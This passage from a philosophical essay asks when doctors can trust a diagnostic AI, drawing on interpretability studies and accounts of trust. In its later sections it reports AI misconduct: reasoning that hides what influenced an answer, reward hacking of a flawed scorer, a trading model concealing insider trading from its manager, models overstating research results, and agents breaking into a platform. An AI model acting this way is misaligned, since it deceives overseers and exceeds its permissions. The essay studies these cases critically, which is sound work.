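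This conclusion is a little hasty, because the doctor can sort past cases by things she already knows, including the system's answer, and check how often it was right when it diagnosed amyloidosis. If 150 of its 200 amyloidosis diagnoses were right, she has a useful figure without knowing what is wrong with this man. But for a rare disease the figure will often come from only a few cases, and it will mislead her if the system reached those diagnoses in a way that doesn't work for him.

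Queloz and Beckmann conclude that past success supports trust in a new case only if the success came from something in the system that persists from one case to the next. So a doctor deciding whether to trust the system's diagnosis needs to know about the process that produced it.

### Which pattern-matching deserves deference?

A sceptic may answer that there is nothing to find, because the whole process is pattern-matching. Queloz and Beckmann grant that mathematics can completely describe a language model. The model turns text into lists of numbers, transforms them through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. But this description applies equally to a model that gives an excellent diagnosis and one that gives an absurd one.

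The doctor therefore has to ask which kind of pattern-matching deserves deference. A natural answer is the kind that bases a diagnosis on the causal structure of the disease and not merely on which words usually appear together. Queloz and Beckmann point out that this restates the old distinction between understanding and parroting. In what they call the reintroduction argument, people who refuse to talk about understanding bring the idea back as soon as they try to separate trustworthy answers from untrustworthy ones.

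The argument also applies to more specific questions. A doctor might ask whether an AI system's diagnosis would change if relevant facts were different, or whether it would stay the same if only irrelevant ones were. She might also ask whether the diagnosis fits with what the system says about the disease's course and treatment, or whether the system has found a rule that unites its cases. Each question matches a philosophical account of understanding.

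The argument works well against someone who says both that all pattern-matching is alike and that some of it deserves more trust. It is weaker against a sceptic who accepts the distinction but keeps the word "understanding" for creatures that mean something by what they say. That sceptic would disagree with Queloz and Beckmann about a word but give the doctor the same advice. The argument also does little to persuade a strict believer in track records, who already separates good systems from bad ones by counting successes. To answer that person, Queloz and Beckmann need to show that looking inside a system reveals something useful that the count leaves out.

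### Sound circuitry

The idea of understanding can help the doctor only if it refers to something researchers could find in a model. Queloz and Beckmann use three kinds of structure from their earlier paper, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). A feature is an internal pattern that stands for something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers strengthened that feature in one model, the model kept mentioning the bridge. Connections let one feature activate another, as when a feature for Michael Jordan activates one for basketball. A circuit is a group of components that carry out a procedure, which may work on cases that are new to the model.

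One of their examples is a circuit that Sheridan Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta. To work out which month comes eight months after June, the model treats June as 6, adds 8 to get 14, and converts 14 back into February. It does the addition with just 28 neurons, which it also uses for ordinary sums, days of the week and hours of the day. Because the procedure is general, finding it gives some reason to expect the model to answer untested sums correctly.

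Queloz and Beckmann call machinery like this sound circuitry. Its parts correspond to the parts of the subject that matter for the task, and its connections correspond to how those parts depend on one another. The match is close enough that the model would reliably give correct answers over some range of cases if it used the circuitry. Soundness comes in degrees. On their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case when the case correctly activates sound circuitry and that circuitry controls the output.

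This can go wrong in several ways. The model may have no sound circuitry for the task, or may have it but not activate it. It may activate the right circuitry but apply it to the wrong thing, like a doctor who reasons correctly from another patient's blood test. Or the circuitry may produce the right result, but other parts of the model may outweigh it. For instance, researchers found a circuit that correctly checks whether an argument is logically valid, alongside mechanisms that respond to how plausible the argument's statements are. As a result, the model is less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a valid argument that all apples are fruits.

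Many mechanisms in a language model work on the same problem at once. Queloz and Beckmann call this polyphony. To add 36 and 59, for example, Claude uses one pathway that estimates the sum at around 92 and another that works out the last digit, 5. Together they give 95. So a crude shortcut inside a model doesn't prove that its answers are unsound, because the shortcut may be part of a combination that works. Similarly, if a circuit that researchers have studied stays idle in a new case, the model may be using another circuit that does the same job, so monitoring a single circuit can raise false alarms.

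Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the depth of a model's understanding from its hold. Depth is how accurate and general the sound circuitry is. Hold is how reliably the model uses that circuitry correctly and the circuitry controls the output. A specialist who knows a great deal about amyloidosis but rarely thinks of it when tired has deep understanding with a weak hold. A first-year student who always applies one simple rule has shallow understanding with a firm hold. Both will misjudge some patients, and their scores could be identical.

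The distinction affects how to correct errors. The student needs to learn more medicine, while the specialist may only need a checklist. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that a model without sound circuitry needs more basic training, while a model that fails to use the circuitry it has may need only later adjustments or more room to reason before it answers. They also require any claim about understanding to specify the task and the range of cases, since a model can define a concept correctly and still misapply it.

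### The preeclampsia experiment

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) includes a medical example from a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers gave the model the case of a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly high. They asked the model which one further symptom to ask about. Its most likely answer was visual disturbances, and the next most likely was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure.

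The model could have reached this answer in two ways. It might have gone straight from words like "headache" to "visual disturbances" because they often appear together in medical writing. Or it might have identified preeclampsia, which the prompt never mentioned, and then moved from the disease to its other symptoms.

Most neurons in a language model respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. So the researchers built a replacement model that imitates the original using features with clearer meanings, and traced how those features affected one another on the way to the answer. Features for the woman's condition activated a group of features for preeclampsia, with pregnancy contributing most, followed by blood pressure. The preeclampsia features then activated features for vision problems and protein in the urine. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders,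 a reasonable alternative diagnosis, were also active.

The replacement only approximates the original model, so the researchers also suppressed the preeclampsia features in the original, without changing the prompt. The features for the disease's other symptoms switched off, and the model's most likely answer changed from visual disturbances to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder and bile disorders. This is good evidence that the first answer depended on a diagnosis. If the model had gone straight from the words to the answer, suppressing preeclampsia should have made little difference, and it would be a strange coincidence for the new answer to fit the rival diagnosis.

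The experiment is evidence about one easy case, though. Lindsey and colleagues call the symptoms "textbook", and they say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They warn that the experiment doesn't show such tools are good enough to justify trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert.

Another of their patients was more like the man in the clinic. He was 45, tired and short of breath, with swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. This is a good question because it helps distinguish heart failure from a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. But the features for loss of blood supply received only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model was weighing one diagnosis against the other. A doctor who saw only the model's answers in the two cases would have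 found them equally impressive.

Basing an answer on a diagnosis doesn't guarantee that the diagnosis is right, either. The clinic's doctor, for example, mistakenly attributed the man's thickened heart to high blood pressure. Queloz and Beckmann claim only that the experiment supports trust in this type of diagnosis for this type of patient.

### Errors that hid an accurate map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained several models on routes through Manhattan, then forced detours by replacing some of a model's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. A model trained on shortest routes produced valid journeys 99% of the time without detours, 66% when 1% of its turns were replaced, and 6% when 10% were. A model trained on routes that wandered at random did much better, but it failed about half the time when 75% of its turns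 were replaced.

The map with invented roads came from the routes of the random-wandering model. Vafa and colleagues tested whether this model might have a good map and only make occasional errors. They added random errors to correct routes, at the rate the model made them, and reconstructed a map from the result. This map looked much more like Manhattan than the first, so they concluded that the model's own map was incoherent.

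Beckmann and colleagues examined the same model's internal activity and reached the opposite conclusion. They could read the taxi's current intersection from this activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. To test whether the model used this information, they changed its internal record to place the taxi at a different intersection, one turn from the destination. The model then chose the correct turn from the new position in 93% of 200 trials, which it never did without the edit.

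The errors occurred because the model misidentified the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, so when the signal for the true position is weak, a wrong intersection can become more active. The model may then choose a turn that exists at the wrong intersection but not at the taxi's position. The signal weakened sharply on journeys that had already taken at least 60 turns and were still at least 20 turns from the destination. These situations made up 0.1% of those on ordinary journeys, but 5.4% on the harder test that Vafa and colleagues had used to draw the map. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal, the share of that test's journeys that kept to real streets rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The model's errors were concentrated in particular situations, whereas Vafa and colleagues had scattered theirs at random, which may explain why the earlier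 check misled them.

In Queloz and Beckmann's terms, the model's understanding of the streets was deep but its hold was weak. It could still send a passenger on a long journey down a road that doesn't exist, and a record of its failures on such journeys would be an excellent guide for that passenger. The internal evidence is more useful to the developer, who can see that the model needs practice on long journeys rather than a new map.

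Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to other models and ran their own version of the detour test.

| Routes used in training | Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | Journeys completed despite detours |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest routes with variations | 17.1% | 0.2% |
| Random wanderings, large model | 99.6% | 63.1% |
| Random wanderings, smaller model | 99.7% | 77.5% |

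The models with poor maps failed on detours almost every time, so their errors did reflect what they lacked. All the models that Vafa and colleagues had tested almost always chose a legal next turn, so map quality shows something that this score had missed. But the smaller random-wandering model did better than the large one with a map of about the same quality, because it lost track of its position only about a third as often. Comparing their maps would not have shown which of the two was better.

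Internal evidence can also mislead. Vafa and colleagues used a probe, a simple tool that reads the taxi's position from a model's internal activity, and it was right at least 91% of the time for every model they trained. Anyone who relied on that probe would have trusted the shortest-route models, but a test of behaviour showed that they failed when they had to handle detours.

### A film critic that read the cast list

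A model can also score respectably while relying on a bad mechanism. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They planted a misleading clue in about 0.3% of the training reviews by inserting one actor's name into positive reviews and another's into negative ones.

The model classified 77% of test reviews correctly when the original names were kept. The researchers then inserted the name of the actor associated with the opposite verdict. Accuracy fell from 84% to 54% on positive reviews and from 70% to 33% on negative reviews, the latter below the 50% expected from guessing. When they planted names in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review that contained the opposing name.

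A few components in the model's later layers concentrated on the actor's name and pushed the model toward a verdict before it had processed the whole review. Switching off such components greatly reduced the influence of the names and had little effect on the model's other judgements.

Swapping the names was enough to expose the problem, and believers in track records can fairly point out that this is a test of behaviour. But Eshuijs and colleagues knew which names to swap because they had planted them. A hospital doesn't know in advance which irrelevant detail its system depends on. It might be the make of the scanner or the phrasing one department uses in its notes. Examining the system's internal workings can suggest what to test. Eshuijs and colleagues used their findings to develop a method that traces a model's early verdicts back to the words that prompted them, which could help find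 clues that nobody planted.

### Is internal evidence just another sign of reliability?

Reliabilists can accept all of these results. Computational reliabilism already allows many kinds of evidence that a system is reliable, and evidence from inside the system can be one more. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) similarly treats the study of a model's workings as a way to evaluate it, and lists predicting its behaviour on unfamiliar data as one use. Durán objects to justifying an output by pointing to the functions that produced it, but Beckmann and colleagues compared the model's map with the actual streets of Manhattan, which is close to Durán's requirement that a system fit with established knowledge.

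The two sides still disagree about why internal evidence counts. For a strict reliabilist, this evidence counts only as far as it has predicted success in the past. An accurate map is a good sign only if models with accurate maps are known to have usually coped with new journeys. On the understanding view, a map that matches the streets, in a model that uses it, explains why the model should manage a new journey, so it gives some reason for trust before anyone has counted successes on journeys of that kind.

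Meehl's broken leg case supports the understanding view because people can reason about it without statistics. A reliabilist can reply that people's long experience with legs is also a track record. It is, but it is a record of how bodies work in general, and people have to reason from it to reach a conclusion about Glotz. Reliabilists who allow this kind of reasoning about AI systems have little left to disagree with, while those who don't allow it have no basis for deciding whether to trust a system with the first patient of a new kind.

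The disagreement could affect which system a clinic buys. Suppose one system has an excellent record but nobody knows how it works, while another has a slightly worse record but researchers have found that it has sound circuitry for diagnosing heart disease. For ordinary patients, both sides should choose the system with the better record. For the man in the clinic, a reliabilist would ask whether systems with sound circuitry have done better with unusual patients. Someone who trusts understanding might choose the second system without that evidence, but the taxi models are a reason to check first whether its understanding holds up.

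### Does looking inside predict failures?

Researchers have begun to test whether internal evidence helps to predict failures in new cases. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether language models would answer correctly on tasks such as manipulating symbols and recalling facts. Their predictions for unfamiliar cases were most accurate when they used internal features that helped to cause the model's answers, and less accurate when they chose features without regard to cause. This supports using experiments like the one on preeclampsia, in which researchers change a feature to see what it does. But the study didn't directly compare internal evidence with tests of behaviour.

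A closer comparison comes from robotics, where *Tri-Info* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts when an AI model controlling a robot will fail. The paper tests the monitor with the model's internal signals and with only the robot's movements and positions, which anyone can observe from outside. Under familiar conditions, the internal signals made no real difference, and accuracy stayed between 0.876 and 0.897. Under new conditions, average accuracy was 0.865 with the internal signals and 0.794 without them. Someone who holds the understanding view would expect this, since the internal signals helped only where past experience was a poor guide.

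*ReAP* (2026) suggests the opposite. It describes a robot monitor that uses only camera images and the actions the model proposes. On unseen tasks, this monitor had the highest average score of the methods compared, though the scores were close and none was very good. Its balanced accuracy was 0.677, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

So internal evidence sometimes improves predictions about new cases, but it doesn't always beat careful observation from outside. Internal evidence may be more valuable in medicine than in robotics, because a wrong diagnosis can look just like a right one, whereas a camera can often show that a robot is about to drop a cup. Neither of these robot studies tests this.

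### The limits with leading models

Finding sound circuitry is much harder in a leading model than in the taxi model, which had to learn one city with fixed streets. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports that most successful explanations of how models work come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. When AI agents do realistic work, their errors build up over many steps, and the mechanisms behind those errors remain largely unknown. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that a method can succeed locally and fail in use because the evidence is about a different question from the claim. A doctor would make this mistake if she read about the preeclampsia experiment and concluded that she could trust the model with heart disease.

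Queloz and Beckmann accept that leading models are too complex to reverse-engineer fully. But they argue that evidence about one kind of task may be enough for a decision about that task, and that small models are at least proof that sound circuitry can form. They also cite research suggesting that larger models tend to generalise better, partly because they have the capacity to learn rare tasks that smaller ones don't learn. This is encouraging for patients with rare diseases, but Queloz and Beckmann acknowledge that a model with the capacity for sound circuitry may not have formed it, or may not use it.

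Anthropic's work on Claude illustrates how partial a view of a model's internals can be. In July 2026 its researchers reported that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report on, control and reason with, on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing, according to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a relay of the company's research feed. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, outside researchers reproduced the main findings on another model, but Anthropic's researchers concede that misbehaviour a model has practised thoroughly may bypass this small set altogether. Someone who inspected only these representations, which are the easiest part to read, would then miss the misbehaviour.

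Queloz and Beckmann expect that the reports developers publish with new models, which increasingly include evidence about internal features, might one day certify that sound circuitry governs a model's work on particular tasks. A doctor who needs to decide this week must rely mostly on behaviour. Queloz and Beckmann suggest trying difficult new cases and changing details, both those that shouldn't matter and those that should. The doctor could run the man's notes through the system again with the paragraphs in a different order, and then with the wrist operations removed. If amyloidosis stays at the top of the list after the first change and drops after the second, the system's answer at least depends on the right fact about this patient.

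## The view that a colleague must also be answerable and well-meaning

Suppose the clinic's AI system passes all these tests, has an excellent record with unusual patients, and uses sound circuitry to diagnose heart disease. The doctor would then have good reason to rely on it. On the third view, she would still lack something she has with a good colleague, who wants the patient to get better, has accepted a duty to give honest advice, and must answer for careless advice.

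### Goodwill and commitment

To argue that goodwill matters, Baier gives the example of a shop where someone has poisoned the food. Customers with nowhere else to go may keep buying there. Even if they no longer trust the other people in the shop, they can rely on security guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's wish for profits to keep him careful. They may still trust the shopkeeper if they think he also wants his customers to come to no harm.

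Guards protect customers only while on duty, and the profit motive protects them only while selling poisoned food is bad for business. But someone who wishes the customers well has a reason to protect them even in situations nobody planned for. Professionals often work in such situations, and their clients often can't tell whether they did the work properly.

Trust may not need goodwill, though. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill's observation that a patient may trust a doctor simply for being professional. Hawley replaces goodwill with commitment. On her account, trusting people to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes her example of someone who always brings too much lunch to work, so a colleague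 gets the leftovers. The colleague relies on them but can't complain if there are none one day. If the two regularly eat together and have talked about tomorrow's lunch, however, the colleague can reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology if left hungry.

Hawley's account also covers distrust, which means believing that people have a commitment but not relying on them to meet it. In an example from the University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment*, a doctor suggests another treatment to a patient who wanted opioids. This is no reason for distrust, because the doctor never had a commitment to supply opioids. Failing to look after the patient's health would be a reason, even if the doctor never promised to, because that commitment comes with the role.

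Commitment suits professional work better than goodwill because clients can find out what a profession commits its members to, but seldom which members care about them. It is less clear what it would mean for an AI system to have a commitment. The clinic's system can print a promise to recheck the man's notes tomorrow, but if the clinic cancels its subscription tonight, nobody will think the system has broken a promise.

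### Reliable but not trustworthy

*Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) contrasts a thief, who relies on a homeowner to leave at her usual time, with a patient, who trusts the family doctor he has seen for fifteen years. Hatherley takes two explanations of the difference from earlier philosophers. The first is that trust depends on motives. Russell Hardin held that when you trust someone, you believe they take your interests into account because the interests are yours. He said he wouldn't trust a fully programmed automaton, even one programmed to discover his interests and try to serve them. The second explanation is that trust involves judging what someone ought to do, as well as predicting what they will do. Hatherley argues that AI systems meet neither condition. On this view, they have no motives, and they can't bear obligations because it makes no sense to blame them. If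 a system's wrong diagnosis led to an avoidable death, people would look to blame the designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital.

Hatherley thinks this could harm patients' relationships with their doctors. As long as an AI system is just another tool, like a stethoscope, patients can go on trusting the doctor who interprets its results. But if systems become better than doctors at diagnosis, doctors will have a duty to defer to them, and patients will depend on something they can't trust. This doesn't quite follow, because a doctor who defers to a better source because she wants her patient to recover shows goodwill, as she does when she refers him to a specialist. He can still trust her to choose the source well and to notice when it doesn't suit him.

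*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) compares three accounts of trust and reaches the same conclusion as Hatherley. On all three, people who trust someone are confident in them, believe they are competent, and are vulnerable to what they do. Ryan thinks people can have this attitude to AI. The affective account also requires goodwill and the normative account a commitment, while the rational account requires neither.

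AI can meet only the conditions of the rational account of trust, which Ryan says describes reliance and not trust. His example is a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal penalties. They can rely on him while the penalties last, but that doesn't make him trustworthy.

Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems made for specific tasks, because more general systems were still speculative in 2020. Many language models now handle unfamiliar tasks, so they don't fit this description, but his reasons don't depend on how many tasks a system can do. He argues that AI feels nothing toward the people who count on it and can't be morally responsible for what it does, and better performance alone wouldn't change either. Even so, some accounts based on goodwill leave room for trustworthy machines. Karen Jones, whose account Ryan uses, wrote in 1996 that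 people can rely on machinery but not trust it, while they can trust agents, "natural or artificial".

### Ropes, functions and monitoring

Nguyen argues that people can trust objects too. A climber who trusts her rope relies on it without wondering whether it will hold. Nguyen calls this form of trust an unquestioning attitude. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes also relies on the ground, but doesn't trust it, because they test it at every step. Trusting an object in this way makes it something like a part of oneself, which explains why people can feel betrayed by a rope or by their own memory. Nguyen presents this as one form of trust among others, so it doesn't contradict Baier's claim that some trust depends on goodwill.

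The doctor may well come to take the unquestioning attitude toward the system. In her first month she looks up every claim, and two years later she reads the answer and acts on it. But she can't tell from this change whether she was right to stop checking. Like a climber with an old rope, she has to ask whether the system still deserves her trust.

Andrea Ferrario and colleagues developed a similar idea for AI in 2020 and 2021, which Durán and Pozzi describe in their survey of the debate, *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (2025). Ferrario and colleagues call it simple trust when a doctor relies on a system without monitoring it. A more complete form adds the belief that the system is trustworthy. Durán and Pozzi object that simple trust is hard to distinguish from reliance, since people rely on many things without constantly checking them.

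Ferrario and colleagues are right that trust and monitoring can conflict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who trusts a friend to drive straight home but secretly follows the friend's car to make sure. It also notes that some precautions are compatible with trust, as when parents lend a teenager their car and buy extra insurance. Similarly, a hospital can review a sample of its surgeons' operations without suspecting any surgeon, and it can do the same with an AI system's diagnoses.

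Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, focus on the system instead of its user. They think a system is trustworthy if it meets obligations that come from its function. Choi restates the account in *The Trustworthiness of AI*: a system is trustworthy with a task if it is obliged to complete the task and has a strong enough disposition to do so. The obligation exists if the designers made the system for that task, or if the task is a function the system has acquired through its history. The system doesn't need feelings to have such an obligation, just as people say that a heart ought to pump blood without thinking that it cares about anyone.

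This makes sense of the idea that a diagnostic system ought to get diagnoses right. But a system's function may not serve the person who depends on it. Suppose an insurer designs a system to find grounds for refusing claims, and it does this extremely well. On Simion and Kelp's account, the system seems trustworthy at that task, even though the task works against the patients whose claims it reviews. Simion and Kelp could correctly reply that a patient needs a system that is trustworthy at a different task, but then the patient has to know what the system is for.

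Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, argues against Hatherley that medical AI can be trustworthy on at least one philosophical account of trust between agents. Philosophers may go on disagreeing about which account is right, but a clinic can still ask whether the system gives its real reasons, who bears responsibility for its advice, and whether its aims are acceptable. A system could do well on one of these and badly on another, and its understanding matters to each in a different way.

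### Giving one's real reasons

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens. It left out the rough estimate it had used. They suggest that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but separately had to find its own way of doing them.

A wrong account of simple addition does little harm, because anyone can check the sum. Another of their examples is more worrying. They gave the model a calculation involving the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't work out, and told it that they had got 4. The model wrote out steps that led to 4, but internally it had worked backwards from 4 to find an intermediate value that would produce it. A reader would mistake the steps for independent support for the answer.

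In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, leave out what influenced them. The researchers gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint.

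On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both mentioned it less often on harder questions. Some hints presented the answer as information that the model had obtained through unauthorised access. Claude mentioned these 41% of the time and R1 19%, though a user would want to know about this kind of influence. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

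The researchers also trained models on tasks with a flaw in the scoring that let them earn points for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

These were early reasoning models, and the hints were artificial, so the percentages may not apply to the systems a clinic would use now. But the doctor could easily face the same problem. Suppose a physiotherapist had written "amyloidosis?" in the man's notes, and the system followed this suggestion but gave the operations on his wrists as its reason. The explanation could be true and still mislead her, because she would think two sources had independently arrived at amyloidosis when the system had only repeated the physiotherapist's guess.

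People do much the same. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe shoppers who chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. In *Inability of rheumatologists to describe their true policies for assessing rheumatoid arthritis* (1986), John Kirwan and colleagues report a similar problem among doctors.

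In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) warn against treating a model's written reasoning as a literal record of how it reached its answer, but add that people's explanations of their own decisions may be no more accurate. It would be unfair to demand more self-knowledge from the system than the doctor's colleagues have.

Still, a cardiologist who says she suspects amyloidosis because of the patient's wrists has committed herself to taking wrists seriously, and other doctors can challenge her if she ignores them in the next patient. A system's explanation may not constrain its next answer in this way. But the doctor can delete the physiotherapist's note and run the case again to see whether the system's answer changes, which isn't possible with a cardiologist who has already read the note.

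Giving real reasons requires self-knowledge, which is different from understanding the subject. The program LOOK-UP understands nothing about falling objects, but it could truthfully report that it took its answer from a table. A model with sound circuitry for heart disease might describe that circuitry wrongly. Anthropic's July 2026 finding that Claude can report on only a small part of its internal processing suggests why. If a diagnosis comes from the rest of that processing, the model may have to guess how it was made, and a plausible guess will resemble the explanation in a medical textbook.

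### Bearing responsibility

*Ethics of AI in Medicine* distinguishes trust in a professional's knowledge and skill from trust in their moral qualities, such as good intentions. It holds that trust also requires accountability, and that talk of trusting an AI system is therefore a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it. Margit Sutrop defends a similar view. Durán and Pozzi object that many AI systems learn and adapt, so their makers can't always foresee what the systems will do.

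Some people think this leaves nobody responsible. Ryan quotes Andreas Matthias's argument that when a machine learns for itself, no one has enough control over its actions to take responsibility for them. Ryan replies that companies have always had to answer for the products they sell, and that a carmaker couldn't excuse a crash by saying the car had made its own decision. Holding companies responsible may make them more cautious about what they release, and he thinks they should be. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whose argument Durán and Pozzi also report, worries that calling AI trustworthy will help companies shift the blame onto their software.

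Philip Nickel tries to keep the idea of trust in AI without holding the system responsible. In his view, a doctor trusts a system when she gives it some of her discretion, for example by letting it estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery. She expects it to work as it should, but the people who built it have the duty to make sure that it does. Durán and Pozzi ask whether she then trusts the system or only its makers. For the clinic, the answer matters less than whether somebody has accepted the duty.

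Bearing responsibility oneself takes a good deal of understanding. On the normative account Ryan describes, trustworthy people must understand what others expect of them and be able to judge whether they should do it. He imagines a friend who confides that he has kidnapped a politician and is keeping him in the basement. Anyone who understood the situation would break the confidence. Professionals sometimes have to do something similar, such as refuse a client who asks for help with fraud.

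Understanding isn't enough. A medical student may know more about a rare disease than the supervising doctor, but the doctor still answers for the treatment. People hold professionals responsible partly so that someone will compensate those who are harmed, and partly to give professionals a reason to take care. The company behind an AI system can pay compensation, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to improve the system. It is less clear what penalising the system itself would achieve. Martin and Mercer think it is still uncertain whether AI could be meaningfully accountable, and point out that people disagree about who should be accountable instead.

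Making a human responsible does not remove the need for understanding. If a doctor has to answer for an AI system's diagnosis that she had no means of assessing, she takes the blame for something she couldn't control. To be truly responsible, she needs time to question the diagnosis, authority to overrule it, and enough knowledge to recognise when she should.

### Having acceptable aims

Organisational researchers have long treated competence as only one part of trustworthiness. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* describes a 1995 model by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman as particularly influential. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party. This willingness depends on how people judge the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Benevolence means wanting to do good to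 the person who trusts, and integrity means keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable.

Understanding is part of a colleague's ability. It may improve a doctor's advice, but it doesn't make her honest. Durán and Pozzi mention Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than twenty years without medical qualifications before a court convicted her of fraud. Even if she had taught herself enough psychiatry to treat every patient well, she would still have been deceiving them all about her qualifications.

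Martin and Mercer compare AI with human employees from a security perspective, using a similar list: benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. They think the last three can apply to AI reasonably well, but that benign intentions are harder to make sense of. One can avoid most of this difficulty by asking what a system's behaviour tends to bring about in different circumstances, particularly when its instructions conflict or nobody is checking. A system can have aims in this sense whether or not it feels anything.

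Martin and Mercer call someone an insider if an organisation has given them access to things it values and they betray that trust by acting in ways that could cause harm. They think the same definition can cover AI. In one experiment they cite, a language model trading stocks received an illegal inside tip. It knew that the company disapproved of insider trading, but it made the trade anyway and hid the real reason from its manager. Its conduct was worse because it understood the market well enough to see what the tip was worth. Martin and Mercer warn against concluding that the model meant to deceive as a person would. It may have pursued the goal of making money without treating the company's disapproval as a limit, though its manager would have received a false report either way.

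Organisations manage this risk among human staff by checking people before giving them access and monitoring them afterwards. Martin and Mercer suggest doing the same with AI, for example by testing a system's honesty before it starts work and then having models from other companies check its output. Checks at the start aren't enough, because most known insider threats among human staff developed only after the person had joined, and a system's behaviour can also change after an update or when it is given new data. When a system has been right nearly every time, people may also fail to notice the one occasion when it seriously misleads them.

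Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a similar argument in October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. He said that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. Companies can take these precautions without deciding what the model's goals are, just as a hospital locks up its opioids without accusing its nurses of anything.

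Even a well-meaning colleague would need such limits. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides the nursery would look better in purple, and paints it. He may mean well, but he has gone beyond what the parents trusted him to do. An AI system that was sure of the amyloidosis diagnosis and cancelled the man's other appointments to make room for tests would overstep in the same way, even if the diagnosis was right.

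Professionals also have to report honestly on their own failures. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested this indirectly by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but both models overstated their results in their write-ups. The models may have misread their own experiments, which would be a failure of understanding, or their training may have rewarded them for sounding successful. Learning to do better research might fix the first fault but make the second worse, because a model that understood research better could also exaggerate more convincingly.

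Capable systems have behaved badly in their actions as well as their reports. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July.

A well-meaning system still needs understanding to do any good. It can't protect the man's interests unless it understands that a needless test would frighten him and that a missed diagnosis could kill him. But the same knowledge would be just as useful to a system whose aim was to sell tests. If the clinic switches to a system that understands heart disease better, the clinic should expect better diagnoses, but it will have to test separately whether the new system admits its mistakes and stays within its assigned job.

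## Whether the signs used to judge human experts work for AI

Most patients don't know much medicine, so they judge doctors by looking at qualifications, asking for second opinions and noticing who gives straight answers. People now judge AI systems by similar signs, especially exam results. But some of these signs work because of facts about humans that may not be true of AI systems.

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that nobody can avoid relying on experts. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. Someone who insisted on checking everything personally would end up with fewer beliefs, with weaker support, so Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), he argued that people who defer to an expert rely on that expert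 to be truthful, competent and conscientious, and to have a fair idea of the limits of their own knowledge. People who need an expert are usually poorly equipped to check these qualities.

The doctor in the clinic knows a lot of medicine, but very little about amyloidosis and nothing about how the system reaches its answers. To judge the system, she needs signs that she can assess without that knowledge.

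### Goldman's five sources of evidence

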